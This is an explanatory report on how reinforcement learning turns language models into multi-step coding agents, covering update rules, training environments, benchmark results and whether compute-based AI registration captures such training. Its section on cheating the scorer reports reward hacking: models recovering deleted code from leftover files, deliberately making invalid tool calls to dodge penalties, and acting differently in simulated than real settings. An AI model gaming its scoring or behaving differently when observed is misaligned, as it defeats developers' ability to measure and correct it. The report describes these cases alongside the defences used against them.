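# Reinforcement learning that turns existing AI models into agents, and whether compute-based registration covers it

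## Background: models, agents and compute thresholds

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained to predict text. Their developers then train them further, and since about 2025 a growing part of this later training has gone into making agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, calling software tools and reacting to the results. The main method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Governments meanwhile began to regulate the most powerful models, and the most common trigger for their rules is the amount of computation used to train a model. Whether such rules cover the making of agents depends on how much of an agent's ability comes from the later training, how much computation that training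 takes, and which computation the rules count.

### From predicting text to fixing bugs

Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model and usually takes the most computation. The developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. It learns through small, repeated changes to its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

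A base model continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, a further-trained version of the same model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

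Now suppose the text is an open bug report in a program's repository (the folder that holds its source code). According to the report, the program crashes whenever a user leaves the date field blank. A base model given this text may well write a second bug report, or a string of comments from imaginary users, because that is the sort of text that follows bug reports on the web.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, such as the result of a sum. Early post-training aimed mostly at conversation and produced chat models. Given the bug report, a chat model explains the likely cause and suggests changes to a few lines. The user then has to find the right file, make the changes, run the tests, and come back with the error message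 if the fix fails.

An agent does that work itself. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call. Its final message may be a single line, because the main product is often the edited code on the user's machine.

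In the blank date example, the agent searches the repository for the code that reads dates, opens the file, runs the program with a blank date to confirm the crash, edits the code and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent receives the failure message in the next round and tries again. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, includes the instructions for its bug-fixing model, which follow nearly this order. They also forbid the agent from changing the tests, and the agent cannot see the tests that decide whether its fix counts.

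These attempts, or rollouts, can be long. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of a training run. The median software-engineering rollout took 249 turns and 93 minutes, compared with one turn and seven minutes for maths and science problems.

The program that runs the loop, together with the tools and memory it provides, is the scaffold, and it can greatly affect how well a model performs. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, without changing the model's weights, using SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. When a search program gave the model the most relevant files and the model wrote one patch directly, it solved 1.31% of the tasks. With the best scaffold of its day, which had special commands for searching, viewing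 and editing files, it solved 12.47%. On a subset of 300 tasks, the model solved 2.67% with a direct patch, 11% with a plain Linux command line and 18% with the full scaffold, so a little over half of the gain came from letting the model act at all. These scores are long out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but the comparison still holds because only the software around the model changed.

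Scaffolds vary widely in how much they do. Among those that *SWE-MILE* (2026) surveys, mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, so the model itself must know how to search and test. Agentless instead follows an order of work that its programmers fixed in advance (locate the fault, repair it, check the repair). It performs competitively, but the model is not an agent because it does not choose its next step.

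Developers can also train a model on the loop itself. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older kind of reinforcement learning for language models, in which an episode consists of one prompt and one scored response. In the agentic kind, an episode runs over many steps. The model sees only part of its surroundings at any moment, its actions can change them, and the reward may arrive only when the task is done. Agentic post-training means post-training on multi-step tasks with tools, mostly by this kind of reinforcement learning. Lambert dates its rise to 2026, after a year dominated by single-answer problems with checkable solutions. It fits a broader shift described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra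 computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger.

### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform in training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares it to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

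Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take roughly a thousand of these chips running for a year at full rated speed, which real training runs do not attain. The American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, set a threshold ten times higher. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough chips to reach the two thresholds would cost about $7 million and $70 million. These estimates assume a rental price they call rather optimistic and exclude staff and any computing beyond the main run.

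*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything above a set value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. The quantity can be training compute, measured in operations, but it could also be a company's headcount, a model's score on a hacking test or its number of users. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. An early estimate matters for any duty that applies during training, such as protecting the weights from theft.

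The research group Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, gives much the same reasons: firms decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable across organisations. Such audits are plausible because a data-centre operator can tell how many chips a customer ran, and for how long, without seeing the data or the model's design. But they are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that all the regimes it surveys rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

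Heim and Koessler add that a developer who wants to escape regulation can easily lower a benchmark score, but cutting compute generally makes the model worse. They also say that because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms and university researchers.

The weakness of compute thresholds is their indirect connection to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also advises against using compute alone.

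The evidence that compute predicts loss also comes from pretraining. Relying on it was reasonable when models received little other training. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended not counting fine-tuning compute, arguing that it would barely change the total and that measuring it would be impractical because many downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times.

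Post-training's share of compute has since grown. By mid-2025, industry estimates reported in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) put post-training at 10 to 20% of a model's training compute. In November 2026, Lambert showed estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing. Pretraining falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. Because the estimates cover all of the two companies' computing, they do not translate directly into the make-up of any one model's training. A company may post-train many models, and run many experiments, for each one it pretrains.

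*Beyond Training* (2026) tabulates the existing threshold regimes and lists none that attaches a duty to the compute used to run a finished model. Scaffolds can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, whose tools and design choices make the underlying Claude model a far more capable programmer.

### Runs, models and developers

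*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, entity or thing be known to a government agency to take part legally in a jurisdiction. Governments register cars, pesticides and securities offerings. For AI, the word can cover any duty to notify or file with a public authority, and such a filing might describe any of three things.

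Regulation can apply to a training run, a model or a developer. The 2023 US executive order applied partly to training runs. Companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned development above the threshold, so officials could learn of a model before it existed. The EU requires providers to notify the European Commission of any model that crosses its threshold. In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of frontier models. Developers would disclose compute, data, tests and known risks, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set total, and would consider all of a company's activities together, whatever the size of any single model.

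Whether a register lists runs, models or developers matters when someone trains a model that another party built. Suppose a small firm downloads an open model and spends a week training it to fix software bugs. A register of runs would count this as one new, small run. With a register of models, officials would first have to decide whether the result is a new model or a variant of the old one, and whether the original developer's computation counts towards its total. A register of developers would leave out the firm because it spends little, but would cover a large laboratory that did exactly the same training.

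Hadfield also proposes registering agents that operate in the economy, so that anyone who deals with one can find out who is legally responsible for it. The rules discussed here concern how agents are created.

### The argument

The case that compute-based registration overlooks agents has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Agency, the ability to carry a task through many steps with tools, comes largely from agentic post-training.
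2. Agentic post-training can be cheap beside the compute thresholds.
3. Large totals of training compute are what trigger registration.
4. Therefore registration misses the making of agents.

In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that many people in the industry expected developers to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning methods that need much less compute than pretraining. They warned that a threshold on training compute would not reflect this change. A year earlier, Heim and Koessler had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulators could leave post-training out of the compute total because it uses so little.

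Premise 1 must be weighed against two rival explanations. Pretraining may already have produced the ability, so that later training only draws it out, or a good scaffold may provide most of it without further training. Premise 2 is about what is possible, so it holds if anyone can make a capable agent cheaply, even if a leading laboratory spends heavily on reinforcement learning. Whether the training counts as "cheap" also depends on whether the total includes the base model's 10^25 FLOP, because a week of training uses little compute by itself.

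Premise 3 is a claim about law, and it has exceptions where something other than compute can trigger a filing, such as the number of users, a company's spending, or an official's decision to designate a model.

In the conclusion, "misses" means that no required filing would inform an authority that somebody has turned a model into an agent. This can be true even if the base model is on a register, since the entry would describe the model before the agentic training. Because premise 2 is about what is possible, the conclusion strictly covers only agents whose training stays under the threshold. A developer whose agentic training alone passes 10^25 FLOP would cross the EU's threshold even without counting the pretraining.

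## How reinforcement learning teaches tool use

Agentic post-training repeats the cycle of attempt, scoring and adjustment, often a hundred times or more. Nobody has to show the model which file to open or which command to run, so what it learns depends on the tasks, the scoring and what it can already do some of the time.

### One training cycle

*DeepSWE* (2025) describes an unusually simple version of this training. The cloud company Together AI and the Agentica research team trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on about 4,500 software tasks. One task might be to fix a program that crashes when a date is left blank. Each task had its own container, an isolated, disposable software environment with the project's code and everything needed to run it.

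In every cycle, the system drew 64 tasks and started eight attempts at each, so 512 containers ran in parallel. Each attempt began with the task description and four tools: a command line, a search function, a file editor and a "finish" command. The model's tool calls ran inside that attempt's container. Attempts at the same bug soon diverge because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. One attempt may open the right file immediately while another spends forty steps in the wrong folder.

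An attempt ends when the model calls "finish" or reaches a limit on steps, time or text. Then the project's tests run on the edited code. Some of them failed on the buggy version and should now pass (fail-to-pass tests). Others passed before and must keep passing (pass-to-pass tests), so the model cannot earn a reward by fixing blank dates but breaking all other dates. The reward is 1 if the code passes every selected test within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* describes running the final tests in a fresh copy of the container, so that nothing else the agent changed in its own copy affects the score.

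The scores feed the weight update, and the next cycle starts with the adjusted model. DeepSWE's training took about 200 of these updates.

### The update rule

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the language model itself. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

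π_θ(aₜ | hₜ)

This is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action aₜ at step t, given the history hₜ. An action is a whole command plus any reasoning the model writes before it. The history is (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where o₀ is the task description and each later o is the output of the preceding tool call. The model writes an action token by token, so the action's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

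For each task the system collects a group of G rollouts, and rollout i earns the reward Rᵢ. Its group-relative advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄, where R̄ = (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

The basic policy-gradient update then changes the weights as follows:

θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇_θ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

The term ∇_θ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) is the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights to make action aᵢₜ more likely in that situation. The inner sum adds these directions over all the steps of a rollout, and the outer sum adds up the rollouts. The update makes a rollout's actions more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The learning rate η, which Golubev and colleagues set to one millionth, controls how far the weights move.

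Subtracting the average makes the update less noisy, as Zhang and colleagues explain. It also lets the model learn from failures, which would otherwise contribute nothing because their reward is zero. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the group's average instead of a critic.

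One complication is that rollouts come from a slightly older version of the model, with weights θ_old. Practical systems therefore compute a ratio ρ for every token, the probability under the current weights divided by the probability under the old ones. For each token they maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. If the token comes from a successful rollout, raising its probability pays off only until ρ reaches 1 + ε_high. If the rollout failed, lowering the probability pays off only down to 1 − ε_low. One lucky rollout thus cannot drag the model far from where it was. Both Golubev and colleagues and Together AI make the upper bound looser than the lower one, which helps the model to keep trying varied approaches.

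The update covers only the tokens that the model wrote. A rollout also contains tool outputs, such as file listings and error messages. The model reads these before choosing its next action, but the training software masks them, giving their tokens zero weight in the loss (the quantity that training minimises). *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on agents that query databases, gives two reasons for masking. Without it, tokens the model never chose would corrupt the gradient, and the model would learn to recite a database's contents instead of learning how to inspect one. In the date bug example, training on a successful rollout without masking would make the model more likely to write the crash message itself instead of running the program to see what happens.

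Experiments support masking, although the size of the benefit varies. *Search-R1* (2025) reports steadier training and better results with it. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), the average score on seven question-answering datasets was 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without. The effect was far larger in *Tool-Star* (2025), which gave the model several tools. Without masking, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper suggests that outputs from several tools may make training less stable. All these comparisons used small models, with 3 to 7 billion weights.

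### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose two of eight rollouts on the blank-date bug succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update makes every action in the two successes more likely and every action in the six failures less likely, with each failure weighted a third as much as each success.

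GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1 with mean p, that is √(p(1 − p)), here √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Success, after division | Failure, after division |
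|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The division changes how much each task counts relative to the others, but not the balance between successes and failures within a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the extra weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the task. This weight is lowest for tasks that the model solves half the time and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so very hard and very easy tasks get disproportionate weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had proposed dropping the division to remove this bias, and Together AI did so.

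Cursor, the company behind a widely used code editor, also dropped the division by the standard deviation when it trained its coding model Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), when every rollout in a group is equally correct, the division inflates the minor differences in reward that remain. Suppose all eight rollouts fix the bug, but seven score 1.00 and one scores 0.98 because it is long-winded. That rollout's advantage is only −0.0175, but dividing by the standard deviation makes it −2.65, the same figure as in the table for a lone failure among seven successes.

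Some systems, including DeepSWE and *SWE-MILE*, compare each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. In the example, this gives +0.86 and −0.29. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that subtracting the full group's mean gives the same values up to a constant factor. Here, the values above are 8/7 times as large.

The table's first row, where all eight rollouts fail, shows a limit on what this training can do. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change. The same happens if all eight succeed, but then there is little left to learn. Only about 8% of groups of eight will include at least one success on a task that the model solves 1% of the time, compared with 83% on a task it solves 20% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the effect in a training run with groups of eight, where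 hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run and easy prompts to 5.26.

So the starting model must sometimes succeed on at least some of the tasks. Practice on easier bugs can then help it learn to fix harder ones. Together AI credits this progression for its results with R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments. When the team tried two other collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, the model often failed every attempt in a group and improved little.

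### Getting to the first successes

Golubev and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open chat model that solved about 11% of their benchmark's tasks. Its main problem was that it wrote commands in the wrong format. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 rollouts that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them, a method called rejection fine-tuning. They masked the turns in these rollouts that had caused format errors, so the model did not learn to repeat them. The success rate rose to about 20%, and they then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model.

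Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on successful attempts and weights them equally. Reinforcement learning also trains the model away from what it did in failed attempts, and it keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes.

The successful attempts can also come from a stronger model, which makes the preparatory stage a form of distillation. *R2E-Gym* (2025) fine-tuned open models on 3,321 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) used 5,016 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both projects produced working agents this way, without reinforcement learning.

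The preparatory stage is optional if the starting model is good enough. Together AI skipped it because Qwen3-32B already solved 23% of the benchmark tasks. The team also tried fine-tuning four versions of the model on Claude's rollouts first, but none of them improved in 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

When a model still cannot solve a task, a developer can drop the task, as Golubev and colleagues did with those that no rollout ever solved, or help the model solve it. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving the model hints about what to inspect without revealing the answer. The hints raised the success rate on previously unsolved tasks from zero to roughly 20%. The team then had the model regenerate each solution without the hint, so that the training data did not depend on information the model would lack in real use. In *What Broke & Why*,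 a practitioner's account of training on one or a few chips, Verma (2026) recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. On a coding task, that could mean a fraction of a point for each test passed.

### Crediting the right action

In the update formula, Aᵢ has no subscript t, so every action in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it was the decisive edit or a pointless look at the licence file. In a failed rollout, the model may have found the faulty function on its third step and then botched the repair, and the update still makes that third step less likely. These errors tend to average out over thousands of rollouts, because useful actions occur more often in successful ones. But Golubev and colleagues call the resulting updates noisy and inefficient.

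One remedy is a critic, which estimates after every step how well the agent is doing. KAT-Coder-V2.5 returned to PPO with a critic. *SWE-MILE* instead derives extra rewards from progress that software can detect. An agent gets partial credit when a relevant file appears in its search results and full credit when it reads it. It gains more for each fail-to-pass test that its edits fix and loses credit for each working test they break. If the blank-date bug involves one relevant file and one failing test, finding the file is worth 0.01, opening it another 0.04, and fixing the test 0.20. Earlier steps receive a discounted share of later gains. Because the reward is the change in progress from one step to the next, an agent gains nothing by breaking a feature and then repairing it. A second container repeats the agent's edits and runs the tests while the agent keeps working, which adds only about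 two seconds of waiting to the average rollout.

*Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor addressed mistakes in single turns when training the successor to Composer 2. If the model calls a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the final reward hardly reflects the mistake. The training software therefore goes back to the faulty turn and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong call. The software then adjusts the model, for that turn only, so that its probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it.

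Developers disagree about rollouts that run out of time or space. Together AI masks them entirely. It reasons that an agent sometimes fixes the bug by step 10 and then edits random files until it hits the limit, and that rewarding that rollout would reinforce the aimless editing too. Golubev and colleagues found that many overlong rollouts are stuck in a loop, and if training discards them, nothing discourages looping, which can then become more frequent. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small trials and left it out.

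### Long tasks

Rollouts differ greatly in length. A synchronous system, such as the one Golubev and colleagues used, updates the weights only after the whole batch is done, so chips sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates rollouts continuously, and another updates the weights whenever enough finished rollouts have arrived.

The drawback is that more rollouts come from outdated weights, and the ratio ρ corrects for this less reliably as the difference between versions grows. Cursor limits the difference by sending new weights to the rollout machines even during a rollout, so its later tokens come from a newer model. Each update changes so little that, for a model of about a trillion weights, the changes compress to a few gigabytes, so Cursor could spread rollout generation over clusters in the United States and Europe.

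Small mismatches here can seriously harm training. Midway through a run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generated their rollouts, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten iterations. The formula for ρ relies on tokens being sampled from the model's full probability distribution, and they no longer were. Performance recovered once they turned the filter off.

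A long task can also overflow the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once. Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how Cursor trains its model to summarise its own work. When the text reaches a set length, the system prompts the model for a summary, and the model continues from that summary plus a few notes on its plan and remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. A summary that omits a crucial detail tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for those produced with a carefully written prompt, and halved the errors caused by shortening the text. In one task, getting the video game *Doom* to run on a simulated processor, an early version of the model worked for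 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into 1,000.

If the reward depends only on tests, a fix in 20 steps earns the same reward as a fix in 200, so developers subtract a penalty for length or cost. Golubev and colleagues apply no penalty up to a threshold, then increase it steadily to 1 at the maximum number of steps. If the threshold were 40 steps and the maximum 80, a success after 60 steps would earn 0.5. Composer 2's penalty rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra step lowers the reward more on a quick job than on a long one. With this penalty, the model learned to make several tool calls at once.

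Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) uses the reward formula R = S − λC, where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the rollout, and λ is the weight given to that cost. The company, which makes the coding agent Devin, sets a different λ for each effort level that users can select, and trains all the levels in one run. Such penalties can also teach the model to give up early on tasks that are too hard. When all eight rollouts fail, their rewards still differ in cost, so the failure with the lowest cost gets a positive advantage.

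### Building environments at scale

Training an agent cheaply requires environments as well as computing, and environments used to be scarce. The natural source is past bug fixes in public code. When a programmer has fixed a bug and added a test for it, the agent can be given the code from before the fix and scored with the new test. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled 2,438 such tasks with runnable code. The number is small because few fixes come with both a clear bug report and a useful test, and because old versions of a project take a lot of work to install. The part of R2E-Gym that Together AI used has 4,578 environments from ten projects.

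SWE-smith reverses the order. It first installs a current version of a project, with an agent doing most of the work, and then creates bugs in it. Yang and colleagues use four methods:

- A language model rewrites a function, or alters it to introduce an error.
- A program makes a mechanical change, such as deleting a condition or a loop.
- A language model undoes a past improvement to the code.
- A program combines several of these bugs into one harder task.

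The system runs the project's tests on every candidate and keeps the candidates that break at least one test, about half of them. A language model then writes a bug report. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. The tasks in a project share one environment, so the whole set takes up 295 gigabytes. Yang and colleagues estimate that separate environments for every task would take up at least 50 terabytes.

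Synthetic bugs vary in how useful they are for training. SWE-smith's least useful bugs came from a language model told to introduce an error. Bugs the model made while trying to rewrite a function correctly were nearly as useful as bugs restored by undoing human repairs. *BugPilot* (2025) uses a similar idea. It asks an agent to add a feature and keeps the result if an existing test breaks. These accidental bugs were harder for models to fix than SWE-smith's bugs or bugs the agent planted on purpose. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains models to write bugs by showing them real repairs in reverse.

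Agents now do much of the work of building training environments. For KAT-Coder-V2.5, one agent writes the installation script and another runs it in isolation, accepting the environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests run and their results are repeatable. Together with templates and a library of earlier solutions, this raised the share of successful builds from 16.5% to 57.2% and yielded more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages. The RepoFactory system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) keeps revising an environment after it works, because a valid task may still be too easy to teach the model much. As Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, Cursor made harder ones during the run. In one type of problem, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it.

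Even large sets of tasks need checking. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. Among other checks, they ran each task's tests 50 times and discarded the task if the results varied, because a test that fails at random makes the reward random too.

### Cheating the scorer

The update makes whatever earned the reward more likely, but the scorer checks only part of what the developer wants. Instead of fixing the blank-date bug, an agent could write code that recognises the test's exact input and returns the expected answer. The tests would pass, the reward would be 1, and every action in that rollout would become more likely. This is called reward hacking. It can happen even when the learning method works correctly, because the score is faulty.

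Cursor gives two examples from its feature-deletion tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of the deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode (the machine-readable form of a program) to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out itself. Developers of these environments try to remove such traces beforehand. KAT-Coder's developers, for example, delete the project's version history because it could reveal the reference solution. A test suite gives the same score whether a model derives a fix or retrieves a known one. When Cursor audited the successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, it found that 63% had retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it.

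The flaw can also lie in how a developer handles the data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer on its interactions with users in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. At first, the team discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. A failure would have brought a negative advantage, while a discarded example brought none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. It made edits less often until the team changed the reward.

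Habits learned this way can carry over to other settings, though perhaps only in part. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models trained with exploitable scorers reliably learned to cheat, and also cheated in a chess test they had not trained on. But they missed some obvious shortcuts elsewhere and showed almost no other bad behaviour. Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the simulation that it would not use in production.

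Most defences also check how the agent reached its result. KAT-Coder's team scores rollouts on qualities such as exploration and honesty, and removes or marks down successes that relied on shortcuts. Cursor has other agents monitor the training for suspicious solutions. Cognition uses earlier versions of SWE-2 to help tighten its scoring programs, and repeats this as the model improves, because a stronger model can find loopholes that a weaker one missed.

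## Results on models that already existed

Premise 1 is that agency comes largely from agentic post-training. The most direct test is to train a finished model further and compare its scores before and after. Several groups have done this with open models since 2025 and reported large gains. But their headline scores often combine gains from post-training (reinforcement learning and distillation from a stronger model) with gains from a better scaffold and from submitting only the best of several attempts at each task.

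### The first experiments

Most early work used SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It contains 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench, chosen after software engineers checked that the bug reports were clear and the tests fair.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights, on past bug fixes from public GitHub projects. The model received a bug report with the full text of the relevant files and wrote its repair in a single answer. No code ran during training. The reward measured how closely the repair matched the human programmer's text, from 0 to 1, or was −1 if the answer broke the required format. After 1,600 updates, the model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

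That score depended on the model writing 500 candidate repairs for each task. A fixed program ranked them using tests the model had also written, then submitted the top one. With 20 candidates per task, the score was 33.6%. The model was also not an agent, because the program set the order of work. Wei and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

In a cleaner comparison, the model received the right files and had one attempt. Its score rose from 5.4% before training to 34.8% after. Much of this gain probably came from learning to write a valid edit, since only 12.2% of the untrained model's repairs were in the required format, compared with 95.6% of the trained model's. Among correctly formatted repairs, about 44% were right before training and 36% after. This doesn't show that the untrained model was the better programmer, because it may have managed the format mainly on easier tasks. Supervised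 fine-tuning of the same Llama model, on data that included worked repairs it had generated itself, reached 29.6%, about five points below reinforcement learning.

Together AI and Agentica trained Qwen3-32B into a real agent, DeepSWE. According to Agentica's documentation, *DeepSWE-Preview*, training raised the model's score from 23% to 42.2%, with one attempt per task and averaged over 16 runs. The team used no stronger model as a teacher, and it removed training tasks that came from the same projects as the test. To get the headline score of 59%, the team ran the agent 16 times on each task and picked one result by combining test runs with a model's judgement. Training added about 19 points and selection another 17. Most of the gain from selection came with the first eight attempts, which gave 57.9%.

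Golubev and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without a teacher model, and they published scores for every stage of training. They tested on SWE-bench Verified and on two monthly sets of SWE-rebench tasks that they had kept out of the training data. All scores are for one attempt per task, averaged over ten runs.

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|
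| Before training | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitating its own successes | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, shorter context | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, longer context | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Reinforcement learning added 18.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, nearly the same gain as DeepSWE's, and most of it came in the shorter-context stage. Golubev and colleagues doubled the context window and the number of steps for the last stage. They also tested the resulting model with the longer window, so some of the extra 3.3 points may come from that window rather than the additional training. The last stage made no clear difference on the SWE-rebench tasks, given a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

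### Distillation and reinforcement learning in one model

A year later, open agents of similar size scored much higher, and distillation was a large part of the reason. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model that solved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Two stronger open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each of thousands of training tasks 3 to 12 times. The researchers dropped the failed attempts and any tasks that these models always or never solved. Training on the more than 12,000 successful attempts that remained raised the score to 57.8%.

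Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 61.4%. About 20% of the model's early attempts ran out of time, text or steps while it wrote and rewrote tests, and roughly a quarter of those attempts had already fixed the bug. Song and colleagues began submitting whatever code existed when an attempt reached its limit, for half the usual reward, which kept the training from collapsing.

Finally, the team ran the trained agent eight times per task, and a second model chose which result to submit by predicting how the tests would turn out, without running any code. This brought the score to 70.8%. Always choosing the best of the eight would have given 76.2%.

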